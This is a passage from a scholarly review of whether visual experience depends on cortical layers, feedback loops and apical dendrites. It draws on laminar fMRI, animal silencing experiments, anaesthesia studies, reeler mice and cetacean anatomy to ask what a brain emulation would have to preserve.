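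With the full picture, a classifier identified the scene best from activity at the middle depth of the cortex, where it was right 80% of the time (guessing would give 33%). With the mask, the outermost depth was the only one where it succeeded in all four people, and at the middle depth it failed in all four. The researchers repeated the experiment with a scan less sensitive to large veins, and they could again detect the hidden scene near the surface in the only two people who gave usable results. That makes the veins a less likely explanation, though the sample is small.

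People saw white in the masked quarter, so the superficial layers of V1 carried information about the scene at a place where people did not see it. Feedback to those layers may help people guess what is behind an obstacle, but it does not ensure that they see it.

In visual illusions, by contrast, people see something that is not there. *The potential of laminar functional MRI in refining the understanding of epilepsy* presents a 2016 study of Kanizsa figures by Kok and colleagues as an example of how an experiment can manipulate activity in the deep layers. The illusory shape increased activity only in the deep layers of V1. The difference from Muckli's result suggests that feedback can reach different depths in different tasks.

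Bergmann, Petro and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical depth profiles in primary visual cortex for illusory and imaginary experiences*, found a different pattern for another illusion. They used neon colour spreading, in which partly coloured rings make people see a coloured square between them, here red or green. In other trials, people looked at a real red or green disc, or imagined one. A classifier could identify the real colour at every depth, but the illusory colour only near the surface and the imagined colour only in the deepest parts. Its accuracy for illusory and imagined colours was only about 60%, where guessing would give 50%, but a second experiment produced the same contrast within a single region of V1.

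The two illusion studies may disagree because Kok's measured the amount of activity and Bergmann's the information in its pattern, or because one illusion involves contours and the other colour. The results for figures and surfaces are mixed too. *Feedback to V1 strongly influences BOLD signal during contextual modulation*, a conference abstract, reports effects of figures in both superficial and deep V1. *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* reports a top-down signal that peaked near the cortical surface and not in the deep layers, and suggests that fMRI reflects synaptic activity more than the spikes that Self's group measured.

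Not all superficial activity is feedback, either. *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map* describes how activity across the layers of V1 should differ by source when part of an image stands out. Feedback from parietal cortex should affect the superficial and deep layers, whereas horizontal connections within V1 should affect mainly the superficial ones. If so, a signal confined to the superficial layers might not involve higher areas at all.

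### Could the layer determine the kind of experience?

Bergmann's results suggest a possible reason why illusions look real and imagery usually does not. Perhaps feedback produces something like sight when it arrives near the cortical surface, and imagery when it arrives deeper. Consistent with this, a classifier trained on illusory colour could also recognise real colour, but only at superficial depths, and a classifier trained on imagery could recognise neither.

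If this were right, an emulation that mixed up the two kinds of feedback might confuse what it imagined with what it saw, though it would still have experiences.

The evidence for even this limited role is weak. Imagery may have been present near the surface without being detected, and a few participants did show it there. Bergmann and colleagues also mention a study in which visual expectations increased activity only in deep V1. Strong expectations may underlie hallucinations, which seem real, so feedback to the surface may not be what makes an experience seem real.

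Illusions and imagery probably also depend on feedback from different areas. Bergmann and colleagues suggest that nearby visual areas send feedback mainly to the superficial layers of V1 and distant areas mainly to the deep ones. This is hard to reconcile with the macaque tracing reviewed by Markov and colleagues, in which feedback from distant areas mostly starts in deep layers but ends mainly in layer 1. Imagery signals might travel indirectly through other areas. If the source of the feedback explains the difference in experience, an emulation could preserve that difference by keeping the right connections, even without the layers.

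### Heard and unheard tones

Experiments so far have mostly compared responses to different things that people saw or imagined. A more direct test of Lamme's theory would compare activity at each cortical depth when people do and do not perceive something. *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex* (Huang, Urale and colleagues, 2023) compared visible shapes with shapes made invisible by rapid flicker, but the scans did not separate depths. For hearing, there is a computer model meant to infer activity in the layers from signals recorded outside the head.

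The *auditory awareness negativity* is a change in the brain's magnetic and electrical signals that occurs roughly 100–300 milliseconds after a tone if people notice the tone, but not if they miss it. In *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra (2023) modelled recordings from 20 people who listened for a repeating tone among many random ones and pressed a button when they began to hear it.

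Their model relies on the direction of current in the apical dendrites. Excitation near the cell body drives current up towards the surface, and excitation of the apical dendrites drives it down. The model contains pyramidal cells and inhibitory cells in layers 2/3 and 5, but no layer 4. For missed tones, the researchers used a feedforward input at about 48 milliseconds and an apical input at 84. For heard tones, they kept both and added a longer apical input centred on 169 milliseconds. Together, the three inputs reproduced 95% of the variation in the recorded response to heard tones and made the model's layer 5 cells fire in bursts.

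The result fits the idea that awareness involves apical input to layer 5 cells, but is weak evidence for it. Current also flows down the dendrites if inhibition acts near the cell body, and a version of the model based on such inhibition reproduced 85% of the variation for heard tones. The researchers rejected that version partly because it fitted the missed tones very poorly, but mainly because it stopped the layer 5 cells from firing. Animal experiments had already led them to believe that this firing is critical for perception. The role of layer 5 was therefore partly a reason for choosing the model, so it cannot count fully as a finding from it.

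Even in the preferred model, missed tones cause apical input at 84 milliseconds, so input to the apical dendrites is not enough for awareness of a tone. The later input would need to differ in some other way, such as its duration or its source, which could be the thalamus instead of a higher cortical area.

### Attention, report and the limits of a layer profile

Comparing heard and unheard tones does not isolate awareness. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, explains that trials with and without awareness often also differ in arousal, attention and expectation beforehand, and in preparation for a report afterwards. In the tone experiment, researchers counted the two tones before the button press and all later tones as heard. By then, listeners were probably following the repeating tone and expecting the next one.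 The extra signal might reflect any of these differences.

In one better design, people do a task at the centre of a screen and fail to notice shapes elsewhere. The experimenter then tells them about the shapes and repeats the task, so that they see the shapes but still don't need to report them. Measuring activity at different cortical depths during this experiment would remove much of the confusion between seeing and reporting, although people may also pay more attention to shapes they know about.

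Suppose such an experiment worked perfectly, and layers 1 and 5 received extra input whenever people saw a shape and never when they missed one. This would be strong evidence that feedback matters for seeing, but it would do little to show that the layers matter. Feedback in a normal brain ends largely in those layers, so the same pattern would appear if experience required feedback but the feedback could arrive in any layer. Recording alone therefore cannot distinguish the loop requirement from the layer requirement. To do that, an experimenter would have to deliver the same feedback to different layers and see whether experience changed.

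### Linton's case for layer 4

In *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, Linton (2021) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the layers of V1, arguing that visual experience depends on feedforward activity, most simply in layer 4. Feedback to the layers above and below would then support judgements about what one sees, without changing how it looks. Linton also has some sympathy for the idea that experience arises in layers 5 and 6, where signals from the eyes compete with imagination. On either view, vision does not need feedback from higher areas.

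V1 cells respond to how far the eyes turn inwards, a possible cue to distance. Linton changed this angle so gradually that people did not notice. They could barely judge distance from it, and he found no effect on how large things looked. He infers that V1 processes information that never enters visual experience, and must therefore support thought as well as sight. Dividing these two roles between the layers is convenient, but his evidence for assigning sight to layer 4 in particular is indirect. A result about eye movements also does not show that all feedback is irrelevant to experience.

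Linton also has to explain masking, in which people fail to detect a picture although V1 responds to it. He denies that this failure makes the picture invisible. If a screen brightens in steps too small to notice, nobody detects any single step, but anyone can tell the first screen from the fourth. Their experience must have changed along the way, so people can fail to detect a change that affects their experience.

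This is a good argument against equating detection with experience, but a recurrent theorist can accept it and still deny that people see masked pictures. In the example, every screen is clearly visible, and the small differences add up to one that people notice. A well-masked picture leaves nothing comparable to notice later. The example shows that undetected pictures might enter experience, but it gives no reason to think they do.

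Anaesthesia is a harder problem for Linton. Zhu's gratings activated layer 4C in unconscious macaques, so feedforward activity there cannot be enough for conscious perception. Linton could add that the animal must be awake, just as Lamme can add background conditions to his theory. But Linton would then need to explain what being awake contributes, and recurrent processing is one of the main candidates. Layer 4 activity also reflects more than feedforward input, since many layer 4 cells in the same experiment responded to parts of the scene far outside their receptive fields.

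If Linton is nevertheless right, even the loop requirement is too strong, and an emulation without feedback might see. On his account, layers could still be useful because they keep one stage of V1 relatively free of feedback. A program could do the same by giving one group of model cells only feedforward input, regardless of how their layer was labeled.

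## Interventions on feedback and apical dendrites, and the theories built on them

Recordings alone can't show whether perception depends on the activity that accompanies it, so researchers have silenced feedback axons, strengthened or weakened the activity of apical dendrites, and compared awake animals with anaesthetised ones. The results suggest fairly strongly that mice need late activity in V1 to find certain figures, and that apical dendrites in layer 5 help them detect weak touches. The implications for experience are less clear. Two theories of consciousness rest largely on this work, and both give more support to the two-input requirement than to the layer requirement.

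### Silencing the axons that return to V1

Cooling V2 or treating it with drugs can remove its feedback to V1, but can also disrupt its indirect influence on V1 through the thalamus and other cortical areas. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, avoided this problem by silencing only the endings of V2 axons inside V1. They injected viruses into V2 in marmosets to make cells there produce a light-sensitive protein that suppresses activity. The protein spread along the axons into V1, where the researchers activated it with a laser while shielding V2 from the light.

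A V1 cell typically responds more strongly as a patch of pattern grows to the cell's preferred size, and less strongly as the patch grows further. The laser affected 41 of 67 cells from three animals. Of the 33 cells analyzed for size preference, 76% preferred a larger patch when the laser was on, and the average preferred diameter rose from 1.27 to 1.83 degrees of visual angle. Responses to patches of the original preferred size fell by 32% on average, while responses to somewhat larger patches rose by 29%. V2 feedback therefore normally strengthens a cell's response to small patches and helps suppress its response to patches slightly larger than its preferred size.

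The effect extended beyond the layers where feedback ends. The preferred diameter grew by 0.30 degrees above layer 4, by 0.59 below it and by 0.95 in layer 4, which V2 axons largely avoid. With so few cells per layer, this order may be due to chance, but the change in layer 4 must have arrived through other cells. Nurminen and colleagues are confident that the laser silenced axon endings in the superficial layers, but less confident that it did so in the deep layers. The experiment therefore roughly tests what superficial feedback contributes, but does not compare feedback between layers.

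Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2014), in *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*, compared V1 in alert macaques with and without feedback from V2 and V3. A rule called divisive normalisation described the effect of patch size well. In its simplest form,

R = E / (c + N),

where E is the input that drives the cell, N is activity pooled from a wider region and c is a constant. Suppose that c = 2 and that feedback raises N from 1 to 4. A cell with E = 12 then drops from 4 to 2, and one with E = 6 drops from 2 to 1. Feedback halves the response in both cases, which simple addition could not do. In the marmosets too, a formula that divides by the influence of the surroundings fitted 79% of cells better than one that subtracts it. Inhibitory cells might produce this division, so a network could combine feedback and feedforward input in a non-additive way even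 if its pyramidal cells had no separate tufts.

*Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex* extends the method to monkeys performing a task that required spatial attention.

The paper reports that silencing the endings of V4 axons in V1 weakened the responses of single cells and made the population's activity reflect the stimulus less accurately. The effects were mainly in the superficial layers of V1 and spread from there to V4. This is good evidence that attention works partly through feedback to those layers, but, as with the curve-tracing task, it is weaker evidence about awareness.

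### Late V1 activity and figures in mice

Most of the evidence on whether behaviour depends on late V1 activity comes from mice. Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, used light to silence V1 and found that mice needed the delayed part of V1's response to separate a figure from its background. According to *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice*, mice with V1 silenced could still detect a figure that differed in contrast from a plain background, but not one that differed from a textured background only in orientation.

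Silencing higher visual areas reduced the extra activity that figures produce in V1, so this activity depends at least partly on feedback. Figures also increased the activity of one class of inhibitory cells, VIP cells, and suppressed another, SOM cells. Since SOM cells inhibit apical tufts and VIP cells inhibit SOM cells, a figure should reduce inhibition of the tufts. Silencing VIP cells weakened the figure signal, as expected if apical dendrites were involved, though SOM cells may also affect V1 in other ways.

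A mouse that licks on the correct side has detected the figure but may not have consciously seen it. Some people with damage to V1 on both sides can detect certain stimuli without conscious vision, a condition called blindsight. They probably rely on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eyes. In the colliculus experiment, inhibiting the upper layers of this structure made eight mice less accurate at finding figures, whether the figures differed from the background in contrast, orientation or phase (the alignment of their stripes). Mice that detected contrast figures without V1 may therefore have been in a state like blindsight. The paper also acknowledges that mice could solve such tasks by learning local features of the image, without grouping them into an object.

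The timing of V1 activity also limits what behaviour can show about experience. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* reports that silencing V1 from 200 milliseconds after a visual change impaired performance only in sessions in which the mice reacted slowly. A mouse that has already decided where to lick can respond correctly without later V1 activity, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it needs that activity to have an experience.

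Silencing a whole higher area also stops the area's own activity, not just its feedback. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task* attributes much of the resulting harm to that loss of activity in the higher areas. Recording from V1 during the silencing at least shows how feedback affects V1. In *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex*, researchers inhibited LM and another higher area in six mice and found that feedback altered V1's response to illusory brightness.

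In awake mice, feedback can apparently make V1 cells fire when their usual receptive field is blank. Many cells respond to a pattern that surrounds a grey disc covering that field. These responses start later than ordinary ones and occur in layers that receive strong feedback, but not in layer 4. They weaken when researchers silence higher visual areas, particularly LM. This feedback seems to drive cells instead of only adjusting their response to other input, which complicates theories that describe apical input as an amplifier.

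### Strengthening and weakening apical dendrites

Experiments on touch have manipulated the dendrites more directly. *Apical amplification* (Marvan, Polák and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to lick for water when a whisker moved slightly. Calcium signals in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells were stronger when the mice detected the movement than when they missed it. Using drugs and light, the researchers lowered the detection threshold by strengthening the dendritic currents and raised it by opposing them. Stimulating the dendrites sometimes made mice lick when no whisker had moved.

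Those false alarms might mean that the mice felt a touch that was not there. They might also mean that the mice had become more willing to lick. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of real stimuli that the animal reports, F is the share of trials without a stimulus in which it responds anyway, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. With H = 50% and F = 10%, d′ is about 1.3. With H = 70% and F = 22%, it is still about 1.3, so an animal could report many more touches without becoming any better at telling a touch from nothing. Even a real rise in sensitivity would concern detection, which blindsight shows can occur without experience.

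In 2020, Takahashi's group found that the link with detection was largely limited to layer 5B, whose cells project to structures below the cortex. Activity in layer 5A, whose cells have denser connections to other cortical areas, tracked the animals' reports less closely. As in the slice experiments, the clearest results come from cells that are not the obvious carriers of Lamme's loops, but in this case the task may explain why. A mouse has to send signals from the cortex to structures that control movement in order to lick, so layer 5B activity should track the response whether or not it contributes to experience.

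The same ambiguity affects a 2009 experiment in which Murayama and Larkum blew puffs of air at animals' hindlimbs. The apical dendrites responded four times as strongly in quiet, awake animals as in anaesthetised ones, and 14 times as strongly when the animals moved the limb. The larger increase might come from feeling the puff, from moving, or from both.

### Anaesthesia and the loss of coupling

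In 2020, Suzuki and Larkum tested whether apical input still reaches the cell body under anaesthesia. As Suzuki and Aru describe, they built a small optical probe to stimulate the outer apical dendrites of layer 5 cells with light, imitating feedback, and measured voltages along the dendrites. In awake animals, the light quickly made the cells fire. Under each of three anaesthetics (isoflurane, urethane, and ketamine with xylazine), the signal faded on its way to the cell body and the cells fired little or not at all. Input near the cell body can still make cells fire under anaesthesia. This difference could explain why anaesthetics abolish consciousness but leave much of the feedforward response intact.

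Coupling between the dendrites and the cell body depended on metabotropic glutamate and acetylcholine receptors, which act through chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. Blocking these receptors or silencing a thalamic nucleus that projects to the recorded area uncoupled the dendrites even in awake animals. The animals remained awake, so uncoupling one patch of cortex does not remove consciousness altogether. It might remove the experiences that the patch normally supports, but measurements of coupling cannot show that.

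Bharioke and colleagues later found that, in spontaneous activity, anaesthesia made layer 5 cells across the cortex fire in synchrony, while their apical dendrites fell out of sync with their cell bodies. Both changes coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness, and no other cell type showed them. Something similar may happen in dreamless sleep. During sleep spindles (brief bursts of rhythmic activity), the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells follow the rhythm but the cell bodies do not.

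These results make uncoupling a plausible cause of unconsciousness, but anaesthetics have many other effects. Widespread synchrony could disrupt experience by itself. In mice, anaesthesia also weakens visual responses in higher areas more than in V1, so those areas may send less feedback. Activating acetylcholine receptors in the prefrontal cortex speeds up waking from anaesthesia, which Suzuki and Aru consider consistent with their account. But these receptors are not only on the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons, so the effect could have other causes.

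Some feedback persists under anaesthesia. In Nurminen's anaesthetised marmosets, silencing V2 axons still changed V1 responses. Huang, Wang and Dreher (2017), in *Silencing “Top-Down” Cortical Signals Affects Spike-Responses of Neurons*, inactivated a higher visual area in anaesthetised cats. This changed the peak response in 10 of the 28 cells recorded in an earlier area, and direction selectivity in 12 of the 28. Feedback can act through basal dendrites, upper-layer cells and inhibitory cells, so it does not always need the coupling that Suzuki and Larkum measured.

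This is some of the best support for the two-input requirement. If anaesthetised animals have working loops but no experience, loops are not enough for experience, and apical coupling is a good candidate for what is missing. But the remaining feedback may instead be too weak or too brief, as may also be the case with the border-ownership signals in anaesthetised macaques.

### Dendritic integration theory

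Aru, Suzuki, Larkum and colleagues built dendritic integration theory on these findings. According to the theory, layer 5 cells connect two loops, one between cortical areas and one between the cortex and the higher-order thalamus, which receives much of its input from the cortex. Activity can pass between the loops only when the cells' apical dendrites are coupled to their cell bodies. It can then spread widely, producing the brain-wide activity that accompanies consciousness. Suzuki and Aru identify the metabotropic receptors on the apical dendrites as the switch for this coupling.

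Some evidence supports including the thalamus. Electrical stimulation of its central part has partially restored consciousness in anaesthetised macaques and in patients in a minimally conscious state. Suzuki and Aru suggest that the stimulation might work by coupling layer 5 cells, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

The theory is more convincing about why people are conscious or unconscious than about why they experience one thing and not another. If coupling rises and falls across the whole cortex at once, it could explain why an anaesthetised person sees nothing, but not why an awake person sees a door and misses a masked face. For that, the brain would have to adjust coupling locally, or something other than coupling would have to select what the person sees.

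### Apical amplification theory

Apical amplification theory is mainly about this selection. Marvan and colleagues note that unseen stimuli activate the same sensory areas as seen ones, only more weakly. Awareness can also change while the stimulus stays the same. In binocular rivalry, for instance, each eye receives a different picture, and awareness alternates between the two. Marvan and colleagues infer that experience requires amplification of signals the cortex has already processed unconsciously, and they propose that apical input provides it. But a loop of point neurons can also amplify its own activity, so the inference alone does not favour dendrites.

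Their better argument for dendrites concerns what a cell communicates to others. An apical tuft receives input from higher sensory areas, the thalamus, the amygdala (which is involved in emotion) and elsewhere. If a V1 cell added all of this to its input from the eyes, other cells could not tell whether it was firing because of an edge or because of something unrelated. In the theory, the cell sums its apical inputs into a single value that changes only how strongly it responds to basal input. A simplified version is

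r = a(1 + kb),

where r is the firing rate, a is the basal input, b is the net apical input and k is the strength of coupling, from 0 to 1. With a = 4, b = 2 and k = 1, the rate is 12. If anaesthesia reduces k to 0, the rate is 4 regardless of b. If a is 0, the cell stays silent however large b becomes. Dendritic integration theory is mostly about k, while apical amplification theory is mostly about b.

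The two theories also differ on whether the contents of the inputs have to match. According to Marvan and colleagues, dendritic integration theory requires a match. They reject this requirement because the amygdala does not send V1 the kind of detail that V1 cells respond to, and cells in higher areas respond to much larger parts of the scene than V1 cells do. In their view, both inputs only need to excite the cell at the same time.

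The theory has its own explanation of masking, based on timing. Feedforward signals reach the cortex within about 80 milliseconds, but the contextual signals triggered by a picture take roughly 100–250 milliseconds. If a mask follows the picture by about 70 milliseconds, the mask is supplying the basal input by the time the apical input arrives, so the cells amplify the mask rather than the picture. On this account, as on Lamme's, an emulation would need realistic delays to reproduce masking, but it could store them without storing any layers.

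Dreams and imagery pose the same problem for amplification as the monkeys' memory trials, because there is little or no relevant sensory input to amplify. Marvan and colleagues assume that apical input alone then makes cells fire, which they call *apical drive*. They include dreams among the examples, which is not entirely consistent with their statement that apical input has little or no effect in REM sleep, the stage most closely associated with vivid dreaming.

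If apical drive does produce dreams, amplification of basal input is not necessary for all experience. It may not account for all waking perception either, since mouse V1 cells can respond when a pattern appears only outside their receptive fields. A point neuron can easily reproduce such responses, because the rule r = a + b gives a response even when the basal input a is 0. But it cannot switch between this rule and amplification. The possibility of apical drive therefore weakens the case for any single way of combining the inputs, although the brain might still need to keep them separate to switch between rules.

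### A mechanism for Lamme's theory

The proponents of both theories present their work as compatible with Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Suzuki and Aru say that coupling shows how the brain controls the influence of feedback, which Lamme's theory depends on. Marvan and colleagues offer apical amplification as a mechanism for recurrent processing that avoids "strong loops", in which cells drive each other in a circle and their activity might grow out of control. Feedback that only amplifies is safer, although they note that inhibition must still restrain it.

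Even if the brain uses a particular mechanism, Lamme's theory requires it only if no other mechanism could serve the same function or if the mechanism itself matters to experience. Suzuki and Aru also describe coupling as compatible with global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which differ from Lamme's theory in many other ways. Evidence for coupling therefore doesn't support Lamme's theory in particular.

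Lamme regards recurrent interaction within sensory cortex as sufficient for consciousness, but in dendritic integration theory the necessary loop includes the higher-order thalamus. An isolated but active visual cortex might therefore be conscious under Lamme's theory but not under dendritic integration theory.

Apical amplification theory also differs from Lamme's in that apical input need not come from higher visual areas. If the thalamus or amygdala supplied enough of it, a visual signal might become conscious without a cortical loop. How often this could happen depends on where apical input comes from, and estimates vary. Marvan and colleagues cite a figure of about 10% for the share that comes from nearby cells. In the tracing experiment on layer 1 of mouse somatosensory cortex, most of the labelled cells were in the same area. The two results may not measure the same thing, but neither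 shows that the tuft receives mainly feedback from higher areas.

### What an emulation would have to include

The demands of the two theories overlap most on the two-input requirement.

| Requirement | Dendritic integration theory | Apical amplification theory |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Yes, including loops through the higher-order thalamus | Not necessarily, because apical input has many sources |
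| Separate inputs | Yes | Yes, at least for waking perception |
| Matching layers | Not if the model keeps apical and basal input apart | Not if the model keeps apical and basal input apart |
| Chemistry of coupling | Something must keep the cells coupled | Something must adjust amplification to arousal |

Layer 1 comes up often in both theories, mainly because the tufts are there. An emulation could assign each synapse to input a or input b and calculate r = a(1 + kb) for every layer 5 cell without recording any depths. Nothing in either theory suggests that the cells would then stop amplifying. But an emulation built from ordinary point neurons would not meet the requirements of either theory if its cells could only add their inputs.

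The role of chemistry is less obvious. In a brain, k depends on acetylcholine, glutamate and other substances that change with arousal. Noradrenaline, for example, reduces a leak of current from the apical dendrites, which makes calcium spikes easier to trigger. An emulation with k fixed at 1 would omit these effects, so it could not fall asleep or respond to an anaesthetic as its original did. Its cells would still be coupled the whole time, however, and coupling is what dendritic integration theory requires for consciousness. To reproduce changes of state, the program would need variables for these substances and their effects.

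Suzuki and Aru's statement that the receptors themselves are the switch could suggest that consciousness depends on the receptors themselves, not just on what they do. If so, no software variable could replace them. Their experiments do not support this reading over the functional one, because blocking a receptor removes both the molecule's activity and its effect on the cell. Some proponents of the theory have broader doubts about conscious machines, which do not depend on these experiments alone.

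### Tests in people and the missing experiment

In *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans*, Dykstra, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that recent methods make it possible to test both theories in people. The work they cite includes magnetic recordings from outside the head that aim to separate deep from superficial cortical activity, fMRI at different cortical depths, and Neuropixels recordings from the human cortex. Fernandez Pujol and colleagues had already proposed using the first two to test their model's predictions about how layer 5 cells behave during awareness of a tone.

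Marvan and colleagues also suggest an intervention that uses magnetic pulses applied from outside the head. An experiment on somatosensory cortex showed that a single pulse can reduce calcium activity in layer 5 dendrites. Applying such pulses to a small part of a person's sensory cortex might reveal whether the person loses a particular experience while remaining awake, and the person, unlike a mouse, could describe what changed.

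Even if the pulse removed awareness of a touch but left the early feedforward response intact, the result would fit the two-input requirement and the loop requirement equally well. The person would have lost both the special way layer 5 cells combine their inputs and much of the feedback's influence on those cells. Experiments that suppress apical dendrites in mice have the same problem.

Separating these requirements would take an experiment in which feedback acts on the same cells with the same strength and timing, but arrives near the cell body instead of at the tuft. None of the experiments above does this. Nurminen's laser removed feedback without replacing it, and Suzuki and Larkum's probe stimulated the tuft without moving real feedback elsewhere. An experimenter could perhaps silence feedback axons in layer 1 and use patterned light to reproduce their effect at the cell bodies, though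 matching the missing signals cell by cell would be extremely difficult. If a mouse could still find textured figures, the place where feedback arrives would not matter for that task.

Moving feedback from layer 1 to the cell body would also change both the layer and the part of the cell that receives it. If the mouse failed, either change could be responsible. Testing the layer requirement by itself would require a brain in which feedback still reached the apical dendrites, but the dendrites lay at the wrong depth.

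## Brains without the standard six layers

The reeler mouse comes close to providing the missing test, because a mutation leaves its cortical cells and their dendrites at the wrong depths. Whales and dolphins normally lack a clear layer 4, birds have no six-layered neocortex, and insects have no cortex. If any of these animals has experiences, the six layers are not necessary for experience in general. The reeler mouse is the strongest case because its cells and connections are mostly those of an ordinary mouse.

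### Scrambled cells and familiar connections

Reeler mice lack reelin, a protein that guides newborn neurons to their places in the developing cortex. In *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional*, Pielecka-Fortuna, Wagener and colleagues (2014) stained V1 tissue from these mice for genes that each mark the cells of one layer. Cells of the layer 6 type were most common near the surface, and cells of the layer 2/3 type were most common in the lower half, but both types occurred at every depth. V1 was therefore more disordered than the upside-down cortex anatomists had long described in reeler mice.

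In reeler mice, thalamic axons still reach their usual target cells. The researchers made axon endings from the lateral geniculate nucleus glow green in mice whose layer 4-type cells glowed red. In reeler mice, the red cells formed small clusters scattered through much of the cortex, and the green endings largely overlapped with them. Overlap does not prove that the cells are connected, but recordings from the whisker area are more direct evidence. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (Guy and Staiger, 2017) describes layer 4-type cells there responding strongly and directly when researchers activated thalamic axons with light. The thalamic input was weaker than in normal mice, but the cortex made up for this with stronger excitation between its cells, weaker inhibition, or both.

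Connections between cortical areas also seem largely normal, so the loops probably survive. Nobody seems to have established where on a cell the feedback ends. The apical dendrites of large pyramidal cells in reeler mice may slant, lie flat or even point downwards. Guy and Staiger suggest that misplaced cells may lack room to grow normally, or that their dendrites may grow towards the axons that usually supply them. If the dendrites do grow towards those axons, feedback could still reach the tufts, wherever they are.

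At least some of the cells' own properties also survive. *Repetitively burst-spiking neurons in reeler mice* examines the cells that would normally become thick-tufted cells in layer 5B. They still fire repeated bursts and keep some of their usual shape, though it varies a lot. But a cell can fire bursts without any input to its tuft, so their bursting does not show that coincidence firing works normally.

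### What reeler mice can see

Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues imaged V1 in seven reeler mice and eight normal ones. The maps of the visual field were equally orderly in both groups, and V1 responded about as strongly. Older single-cell recordings, which Guy and Staiger review, showed the usual kinds of receptive field. More cells than normal had very broad receptive fields or no preferred orientation, but this may be because the researchers sampled a different mix of cells, since depth is a poor guide to cell type in reeler mice.

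Reeler mice can turn their heads to follow moving stripes as fine as those normal mice can follow, but this reveals little about the cortex because circuits below it control the reflex. A better test is how much the reflex improves through one eye when the other is closed for a week and the mice are tested daily. This improvement depends on the visual cortex, and it was about 20% in reeler mice and 19% in normal ones.

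The hardest test did reveal a deficit. Mice had to swim towards a horizontal grating, which marked a platform, and away from a vertical one. Four reeler mice learned this about as quickly as five normal mice and still remembered it two months later. The researchers then made the two orientations more similar. Normal mice could tell the gratings apart down to a difference of about 11 degrees, but reeler mice needed a difference of about 27 degrees.

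The loss of layers or the mutation's other effects may have caused this deficit. Reeler mice have fewer of one type of retinal cell. *Whisking Behaviour Reveals Stronger Evidence of Habituation in Homozygous Reeler Mice* also lists damage to the cerebellum, the spinal cord and the superior colliculus, the last of which helps mice detect figures. Reelin also increases the current through NMDA receptors at synapses in adult animals, so reeler mice, which lack it, might have weaker spikes in their apical tufts for reasons unrelated to layers.

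Guy and Staiger propose a way to separate these causes. Researchers can now breed mice that lose reelin only in adulthood, after the layers have formed. If reeler mice were worse than these mice at telling orientations apart, abnormal development would be the likely cause. At the time of writing, Guy and Staiger knew of no study comparing the senses of the two kinds of mice.

These complications make it hard to attribute reeler mice's deficits to their abnormal cortical layers, but they give much less reason to discount what the mice do well.

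Guy and Staiger conclude that "layers as such have no function" in processing information. That seems too strong, given the orientation deficit and how simple most of the tests were. A more relevant test of Lamme's theory would use the textured figures that normal mice cannot find without late V1 activity. If reeler mice could find them, and silencing their higher visual areas reduced V1's response to the figures, feedback would be playing its usual role in perception without the layers.

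Layers might still help the brain save wiring or coordinate the timing of signals. Guy and Staiger calculate that an extra millimetre of axon delays a signal by about 0.77 milliseconds. If one cell's axon is a millimetre longer than normal and its neighbour's is a millimetre shorter, their signals arrive more than 1.5 milliseconds apart. Coincidence firing in the rat slices worked best within a window a few milliseconds wide. One such shift would therefore often do little harm, but shifts could add up over several synapses. An emulation could avoid the problem by storing the delays.

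The reeler mouse is therefore evidence against the layer requirement, or at least against the part of it about depth. Its cortex lacks the normal layers, so feedback cannot end in them, yet it behaves so much like its normal littermates that anyone who thinks ordinary mice have experiences has little reason to doubt that reeler mice do too. It is not evidence against the other two requirements, because reeler mice seem to have loops between cortical areas, and their pyramidal cells have apical dendrites that may still receive feedback separately.

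### Whales and dolphins

In the standard picture of sensory cortex, thalamic input arrives in layer 4, which most feedback avoids. Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) seem to lack a clear layer 4. *The primary visual cortex of Cetartiodactyls* reports that a standard cell stain showed no conventional layer 4 in any of the marine species examined, but that staining for a particular protein revealed a diffuse band of cells that might do the same job. *The claustrum of the bottlenose dolphin Tursiops truncatus (Montagu 1821)* describes the beginnings of a layer 4 in one part of the dolphin's visual cortex and none in another. The lack of a visible layer 4 therefore may not mean that its function is missing.

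Cetaceans and elephants lack the small cells of layer 4, so their thalamic axons presumably contact pyramidal cells directly, on either the basal or the apical dendrites, as *A brief sketch across multiscale and comparative neuroanatomical features* suggests. *Age-related changes in the primary auditory cortex* reports that anatomists believe thalamic axons enter the dolphin cortex through layer 1 and mainly contact cells in layer 2.

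If feedback in dolphins also ends in layer 1, as it does in macaques, rats and mice, it might arrive together with thalamic input. The cells could still keep the two apart by receiving them on different branches. But if both reached the same tufts, the cells could not separate feedback from feedforward input in the way the two-input requirement describes.

For now this is speculation. Stains show where cells are but don't trace axons to their source, and *Neuroanatomy of the Cetacean Sensory Systems* notes that few studies have followed the visual pathway beyond the point where the optic nerves cross. The existing evidence counts only against a strict layer requirement, under which a brain must have a distinct layer 4 that feedback avoids. Someone who requires only that feedback reach layer 1 can accept everything known about whales, whose layer 1 is unusually thick.

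### Layer-like circuits in birds

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In mammals, much of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, became the neocortex. In birds, most of it looks like separate clusters of cells. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, found that the bird pallium is more ordered than it looks. They mapped the direction of nerve fibres in pigeon brains with polarised light, and used tracers to follow connections in pigeons and barn owls.

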